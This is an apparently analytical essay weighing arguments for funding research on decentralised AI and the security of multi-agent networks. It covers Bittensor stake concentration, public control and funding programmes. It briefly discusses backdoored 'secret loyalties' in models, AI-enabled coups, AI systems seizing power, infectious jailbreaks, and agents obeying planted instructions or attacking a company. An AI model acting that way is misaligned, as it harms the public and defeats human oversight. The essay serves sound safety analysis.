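1. A few companies develop most frontier AI, so a small number of people decide how to build and use it.
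2. This is dangerous, because those people could use AI against the public's wishes or keep its benefits for themselves.
3. Spreading data, compute, governance and benefits among as many parties as possible would reduce the danger.
4. Decentralisation will fail if a few participants can capture the system, for example by hacking or bribery.
5. Researchers should therefore develop ways to secure decentralised AI now.

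The collective-behaviour argument starts from agents that people already use:

1. Agents with different owners already form networks whenever they deal with websites, people or other agents.
2. Such networks can fail, or come under attack, in ways that checks on single agents miss, and they have few defences.
3. Nobody can supervise them centrally, because the owners have little incentive to hand over control and the task grows with the network.
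4. Researchers should therefore build defences while the number of agents is still small.

Neither argument depends on the other. Someone who thinks decentralised training would put dangerous models in too many hands can still want the AI agents of airlines, banks and individuals to deal with one another safely, since those agents will have different owners however companies train the models behind them. Someone can also worry about concentrated power while expecting companies to keep most agents inside their own systems. Some accept both arguments. ARIA, for example, hopes for an era of many agents that each faithfully represent someone, rather than one all-powerful AI.

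The institute advertised five research posts, all for work that the collective-behaviour argument supports. None covered poisoned updates, backdoors in shared models or checks on remote machines, the topics that matter most for stopping a saboteur from capturing a training run. The case for this programme therefore rests mainly on the collective-behaviour argument, even if concentrated power is the larger worry.

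### The danger of concentrated power

The institute gave only brief evidence for the danger. It noted that most big AI companies had not avoided military work, and that most governments are deeply interested in AI as a military or geopolitical tool. It also warned that companies might stop offering their best models to the public, especially if they became more useful in war and finance.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a more detailed case in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone trying to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. AI systems able to replace those people would remove this check. A head of state could openly staff the army and civil service with AI that obeys only them. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, which is a type of backdoor, before a government starts using it. A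 small group could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

Davidson considers this danger much more neglected than the risk that AI systems will seize power for themselves. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* thought the two dangers were linked, because plotters would have to trust their AI and would have few people left to control it if it turned out to have aims of its own. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they explain why concentration could be dangerous even if every model did exactly what its controllers wanted.

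Decentralisation could help because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains, an attacker who wants to control a highly decentralised system must compromise many parties, which is usually harder than a focused attack on one. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that dividing responsibilities makes one compromised component less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Shared control and shared access

Whether decentralisation makes misuse less likely depends on what the parties share. Suppose any given person has a 10% chance of misusing a powerful AI system, and nine people decide independently.

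| Who can use the system | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 10% |
| Any five of the nine, acting together | 0.09% |
| Each of the nine separately, with their own copy | 61% |

In an example with invented probabilities, requiring five people to agree makes misuse about a hundred times less likely than trusting one person, while giving everyone a copy makes it about six times more likely. Real projects face the same choice. Every participant in Covenant-72B received a full copy of the model, and the organisers then published it. Pluralis's design is closer to shared control because nobody can assemble the complete weights, although anyone who can send requests to such a model could still ask for help with something harmful.

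Critics of decentralisation worry about this wider access. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a request for help with a weapon and close the customer's account, but nobody can do that to a person who runs the model at home. This objection is strongest for models that would let one person do great harm. Wider access could help prevent a coup, because the plotters need to overpower everyone else, and their opponents would be safer with similar tools. Publishing a model could therefore make a coup less likely and an attack by an individual more likely. In its argument, the institute doesn't explain how to weigh one risk against the other.

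The leading developers' advantage in computing power weakens the argument further. A shared model trained with roughly a thousandth of their compute could help people who would otherwise have no access to AI, but it wouldn't offset a small group's exclusive use of a far better model. Besides compute, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* lists cloud infrastructure, specialised chips, data, talent and routes to market among the factors that shape who can produce AI. Training over the internet does little to address most of these.

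Shared control also works only if the nine people in the example are independent. If one founder employs them all, or one investor can outvote them, the chance of misuse goes back to 10%.

### How power gathers again in Bittensor

Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated Covenant-72B, is a good test of that independence because its records are public. It consists of "subnets", each a marketplace for one kind of AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026 and put the market value of the network's currency, TAO, at $3.4 billion. In each subnet, participants called miners do the work and validators score it. Miners and validators each receive 41% of the subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner receives 18%.

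A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens committed to it. For each miner, the network takes the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores and lowers any higher score to that median. If a validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0, and two others with 20% each give it 0.8 and 0.9, the weighted median is 0 and the miner earns nothing, however good its work is. The system can resist dishonest validators only while they hold less than half of the stake.

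*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how widely this power was spread. It analysed the records of 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) in all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. The table gives figures for the median subnet.

| | All wallets | Validators only |
|---|---|---|
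| Share of stake held by the richest 1% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of rewards earned by the top 1% | 24% | 69% |

The validator figures better indicate who controls the scores, because miners don't vote. They are less extreme than the headline figure of 90%, but in most subnets a very small group of validators could still decide who got paid.

However, one person can own several wallets, in which case real concentration is worse than it looks. On the other hand, a validator's stake may include tokens that many smaller holders have delegated to it. The percentages may also exaggerate the inequality on any given day, because a subnet has at most 256 participants at a time. Where Lui and Sun counted thousands of wallets, they probably included many that had already left.

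Payment depended more on wealth than on performance. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance score. But the performance score only measures how much validators agree, so it is an imperfect measure of quality.

Bittensor's supporters have some replies to this evidence. Lui and Sun found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Their index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, typically settled near 0.08 after six months, about the score that 12 or 13 equal holders would produce. The data also end the day before a major reform in February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how much each subnet received. The reform let token holders decide this through their stakes. Lui and Sun expected the change to affect concentration and called for new measurements. They work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralised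 AI platform, so they have a conflict of interest.

The reform may not have solved the problem. The number of subnets had doubled by March 2026, and small, new subnets were the most concentrated in the earlier data. Gaining control of a subnet could also be cheap. The subnets' own tokens were worth about $1.4 billion in total, or $11 million per subnet on average, so half of an average subnet's tokens would cost about $5.5 million at market prices. Buying that many would push the price up, but a large company or a government could afford to spend far more than that.

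Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. Large holders could get around this by splitting their tokens among many wallets, unless creating extra identities were expensive. After Covenant AI left the network and accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling it, people close to Steeves announced a different reform, according to BTC-ECHO. It would tie subnet ownership more closely to tokens the owner has locked up. Owners would then have more to lose if they mistreated participants, but the people with the most tokens would still have the most power.

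### Other projects that recentralised

Other blockchain projects have had similar difficulties. In *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025), Motepalli and Jacobsen examined ten prominent blockchains on which voting power depends on stake, and found that a few validators held much of that power. Voting power is also highly concentrated in many decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members usually vote with tokens, and turnout is low, according to work from 2023 cited in *A Longitudinal Analysis of DAO Decentralization*.

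Some people want AI agents to vote on behalf of DAO members who are tired of making decisions, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. This would raise turnout, but if most members' agents used the same commercial model, its developer could influence thousands of votes at once.

Advocates of decentralisation often give some participants special roles too. Singh and colleagues suggest a network of "super-nodes", machines with more resources than the rest, to hold bad actors to account. They believe this needn't compromise decentralisation, citing the internet, where large companies help the system but anyone who follows the standards can take part. In practice the trusted party varies by project. *HadAgent* (2026) describes Bittensor's scoring as fundamentally subjective, and TensorOpera, which runs language models on scattered processors, as centrally orchestrated.

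This evidence supports the institute's premise that decentralised systems are open to capture, but it offers less support for the conclusion that security research is the remedy. Large token holders bought or earned their tokens and voted under the published rules, so they didn't need to hack or bribe anyone. Preventing this takes different voting rules, limits on ownership or legal duties for founders, and robust aggregation provides none of these.

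### Public control as an alternative

Governments could also respond to concentrated power by leaving frontier development with a few companies and putting them under stronger public control. They could require outside audits, including tests for secret loyalties, give several independent bodies access to the most capable models, and require more than one institution to approve military uses. Davidson and his co-authors mostly recommend such checks, so their work supports the institute's first two premises much better than its third.

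Public control has the advantage of applying to the models that already matter most. Regulators need to inspect only a few companies, and those companies can still switch a model off. A successful network of small participants, by contrast, would weaken compute regulation.

But the government may be the threat, as when a head of state plans the coup. Companies can also capture their regulators, and one country's laws do little for people elsewhere. The institute made a version of this last point, arguing that shared governance isn't enough if one company or foreign government controls all the compute, because even an elected government would then find it hard to prevent misuse. This is probably the best reason to distribute compute as well as voting power. However, it supports publicly owned data centres in several countries at least as well as an open network of strangers.

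The two approaches also overlap. If five governments jointly owned a data centre and none could use it without the others' consent, this would count as decentralised AI under the institute's definition, because independent parties would share its governance. It would provide the shared control in the nine-person example without giving everyone a copy. The power-concentration argument therefore supports dividing control more strongly than it supports training models across the internet.

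### How much of the collective-behaviour argument is already true

Agents with different owners already interact, but this is not yet typical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, notes that most current cases involve teams of agents directed by one party. *Governance by Design* (2026) argues that existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, are broadly adequate for such teams, but that internet-wide networks of agents need new institutions. OpenClaw's tens of thousands of installations and the many agents on Moltbook suggest that these networks are no longer purely hypothetical.

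The institute also claimed, without giving figures, that most agents lack jailbreak protection, input checks, access controls and proper logs. The tests on OpenClaw support the general point, but they suggest that owners often fail to switch on existing defences. Safer default settings might therefore protect more people this year than new research would. Default settings can't stop collusion or attacks divided among several owners' agents, because nobody has a reliable defence against these.

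Companies can supervise part of these networks centrally, so the premise that nobody can is only partly right. Many independently owned agents run on models from a handful of companies, which can see the agents' requests and close their accounts. Marketplaces for add-ons can remove malicious ones, just as email providers filter spam for millions of people who never agreed on a common supervisor. Together, these companies could catch a lot of malicious activity, but they would miss agents that run on downloaded models and might not share what they saw.

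Central supervision would also let a few companies see everyone's affairs. Singh and colleagues argue that coordinating billions of personal agents, each with access to private data, requires a decentralised framework to avoid creating a surveillance state. On this view, central supervision is undesirable even where it is possible. A reader who cares mostly about preventing attacks might accept the surveillance in exchange for security, but one who is persuaded by the power-concentration argument probably would not.

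### Lessons from securing the internet

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) shares the institute's view that it is better to make agent networks safe "from the very beginning". ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* also argues for acting now, because programmable cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical just as agents become more capable. The history of the internet partly supports starting early, but it also includes counterexamples.

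Email is a good example of the harm that waiting can cause. Its designers in the early 1980s gave receivers no way to confirm who had sent a message, and spammers exploited this for decades while engineers added checks one at a time. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks, had a similar weakness. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecom company tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally announced to other networks that it was the best route to the site. Those networks passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Engineers later developed a way to verify such announcements, but networks have taken many years to adopt it.

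Security added late can still work, as it did on the web. Early websites sent everything unencrypted. Encryption became available in the mid-1990s, but most sites did not use it until certificates became free and browsers began to warn visitors about unprotected pages. The share of pages Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections then rose from under 60% in 2017 to about 80% in early 2020.

Early standards can also be bad. Wi-Fi had an encryption scheme called WEP from 1997, but by 2001 researchers had shown how to recover its keys. Many people kept using it for years afterwards because their equipment depended on it.

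These cases differ partly in who benefits from adopting the protection. A website that adds encryption protects its own visitors at once, and a few browser makers could press all the other websites to add it. Checks on internet routes work well only when many networks take part, and nobody could force them to. If 30% of agents' owners adopt a defence that works for each owner alone, such as a sandbox, it protects 30% of agents. If the defence needs both sides of an exchange to take part, such as labels recording where information came from, the same adoption protects only 0.3² = 9% of exchanges between randomly chosen agents.

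The case for an early start is therefore strongest for identities, provenance labels and other standards that owners must share. It is weaker for filters and sandboxes, which owners can add later, and for anything that depends on knowing how attackers will behave, since researchers first demonstrated infectious jailbreaks only in 2024. A standard that fixed today's defences in place could prove inadequate, as WEP did.

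### Whether companies will solve the problem themselves

Companies have good reasons to make agents safe enough to sell. *Governance by Design* notes that Google's Agent2Agent protocol launched in April 2025 with more than 50 partners. Large technology companies also pay for academic work on the subject. The supporters of *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) include a research programme partnered with Alibaba, Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and VMware, and another sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

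But the measures that protect a company's customers may differ from those that protect everyone else. Suppose a filter against infectious jailbreaks costs an agent's owner $20 a year. It saves the owner $10 in expected losses and saves other people $40, because the agent no longer passes attacks on. The filter is worth $50 in total, but an owner who considers only their own losses won't pay $20 for it. Pollution creates the same problem, and governments usually respond to it with rules or taxes. Companies also have little reason to help customers switch to a rival's agents, or to publish logs that would reveal their own failures.

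The funders behind the Cooperative AI Foundation's call expect market forces to solve some of these problems and others to "fall through the gaps". They ask applicants to identify a clear failure of markets, incentives or coordination that makes a commercial solution unlikely. This test is sensible, and some parts of the institute's programme would pass it more easily than others. A tool that monitors a customer's own agents is much easier to sell than one that works only after dozens of competitors have agreed to share signals.

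### Should security come before safety?

Security means protection against attackers, while safety also covers harm a system causes without an attacker. The institute chose to begin with security because, in its view, people were building "agent economies" without reasonable security mechanisms, "let alone safety ones".

There is a good case for this order. Training an agent's values carefully achieves little if a stranger can redirect the agent with a hidden instruction. Safety measures also depend on security, since an overseer can't rely on logs that an attacker can change. And attacks give researchers a clear test, because they can measure how often an agent obeys a planted instruction. It is harder to agree on whether the agent's ordinary behaviour is good for society.

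"Security first" fails as a general rule, though, in several of the cases that make agent networks worrying. Two driving models blocked an ambulance because they had learned different countries' habits, although nobody had attacked them. Agents that follow their owners' instructions perfectly can still cause a price crash or exhaust a fishery. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company's own agents were the attackers, so protection against outsiders would not have removed the cause. Better security can even increase the danger in a coup, because an AI workforce that nobody can tamper with is more useful to a dictator.

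In practice, much of the work protects against both accidents and attacks. Sandboxes limit the damage from either, and a monitor can detect unusual behaviour whether or not anyone intended it. The institute's own projects on anomaly detection and formal guarantees cover accidents too. Its argument supports spending more on basic protections that owners have neglected, but not postponing research on how agents behave together when each is well protected.

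### Who pays for the research

The AI Safety Fund, which supports the institute, has more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund chose the institute's project and ten others from over 100 proposals, and gave them an average of about $455,000 each. Only one other funded project, at the University of Toronto, is clearly about groups of agents. It examines how sanctions can regulate their behaviour.

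Much larger sums followed in 2026. In June, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org, announced up to $10 million for research on networks of agents with different owners. The call had two funding tiers, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, for projects of one to two years. It closed in August, and the funders planned to announce awards in the autumn.

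ARIA has a larger programme of its own, with a budget of £49.8 million for tools that let agents deal with one another securely in untrusted settings (*Scaling Trust call for proposals*, 2026). Teams can apply for between £100,000 and £3 million, and the next cut-off is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Part of the money will fund an arena where agents run organisations in a small real economy, trading and operating machines, while teams compete for a prize pool of several million pounds. The arena is due to open in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. ARIA also contributes to the $10 million call, so the two budgets may overlap. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* programme also makes grants for work on security and decentralised cooperation.

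Some of this money comes from the companies whose power worries the institute. Several of them backed the AI Safety Fund, and two of the five organisations behind the $10 million call are part of Google. This doesn't discredit the research, and the companies would also benefit from safer agent networks. But they have less reason to pay for research that would reduce their lead. The $10 million call also excludes research aimed at advocating particular policies or laws, so people who favour stronger public control would need to find much of their funding elsewhere.

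### How neglected the field is

Researchers have worked on the main defences for shared models for nearly a decade, and on Byzantine faults for much longer, so the security of these models isn't neglected overall. But there is still little evidence from large language models trained by strangers.

Research on agent networks was more neglected when the institute launched in 2025. The name "multi-agent security" was less than two years old, and the field had little dedicated funding. Since then, researchers have published many attacks and detectors, and ARIA alone has committed about £50 million. An additional grant now probably achieves less than it would have in 2025, at least on topics that the new programmes cover. Neither of the big 2026 programmes is mainly about shared training, so a funder who accepts the power-concentration argument may find more neglected work there.

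### What a sceptical funder might support instead

Agent networks compete for priority with many other AI safety problems. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out a research agenda that gives multi-agent risks half of one of its three sections. The rest covers why models learn unintended goals, how to design tests that predict a model's behaviour in real use, and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that Schmidt Sciences offered awards of up to $1 million and others of $1 million to $5 million or more for this agenda. A sceptic could argue that these problems come first, because a network of agents that nobody can align individually is unlikely to be safe as a group. The reply is that aligned agents can still harm one another, as the driving models did, so aligning each agent wouldn't be enough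 to make the network safe.

A funder who fears concentrated power but doubts that community training can reduce it could pay for tests that detect secret loyalties, or for designing legal arrangements to share control of large data centres. A funder who accepts the need for secure agents but distrusts blockchain projects can point to the $10 million call. According to Granted AI, it excludes proposals that merely apply standard mechanisms, such as blockchain-based identity, without addressing problems specific to AI agents.

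The cheapest option may be to pay programmers to make existing protections the default in popular free assistants. An assistant's maintainers can turn on sandboxing and checks on remembered instructions for all its new users. This would not address collusion between agents with different owners, but it doesn't require anyone to accept decentralisation as a goal.
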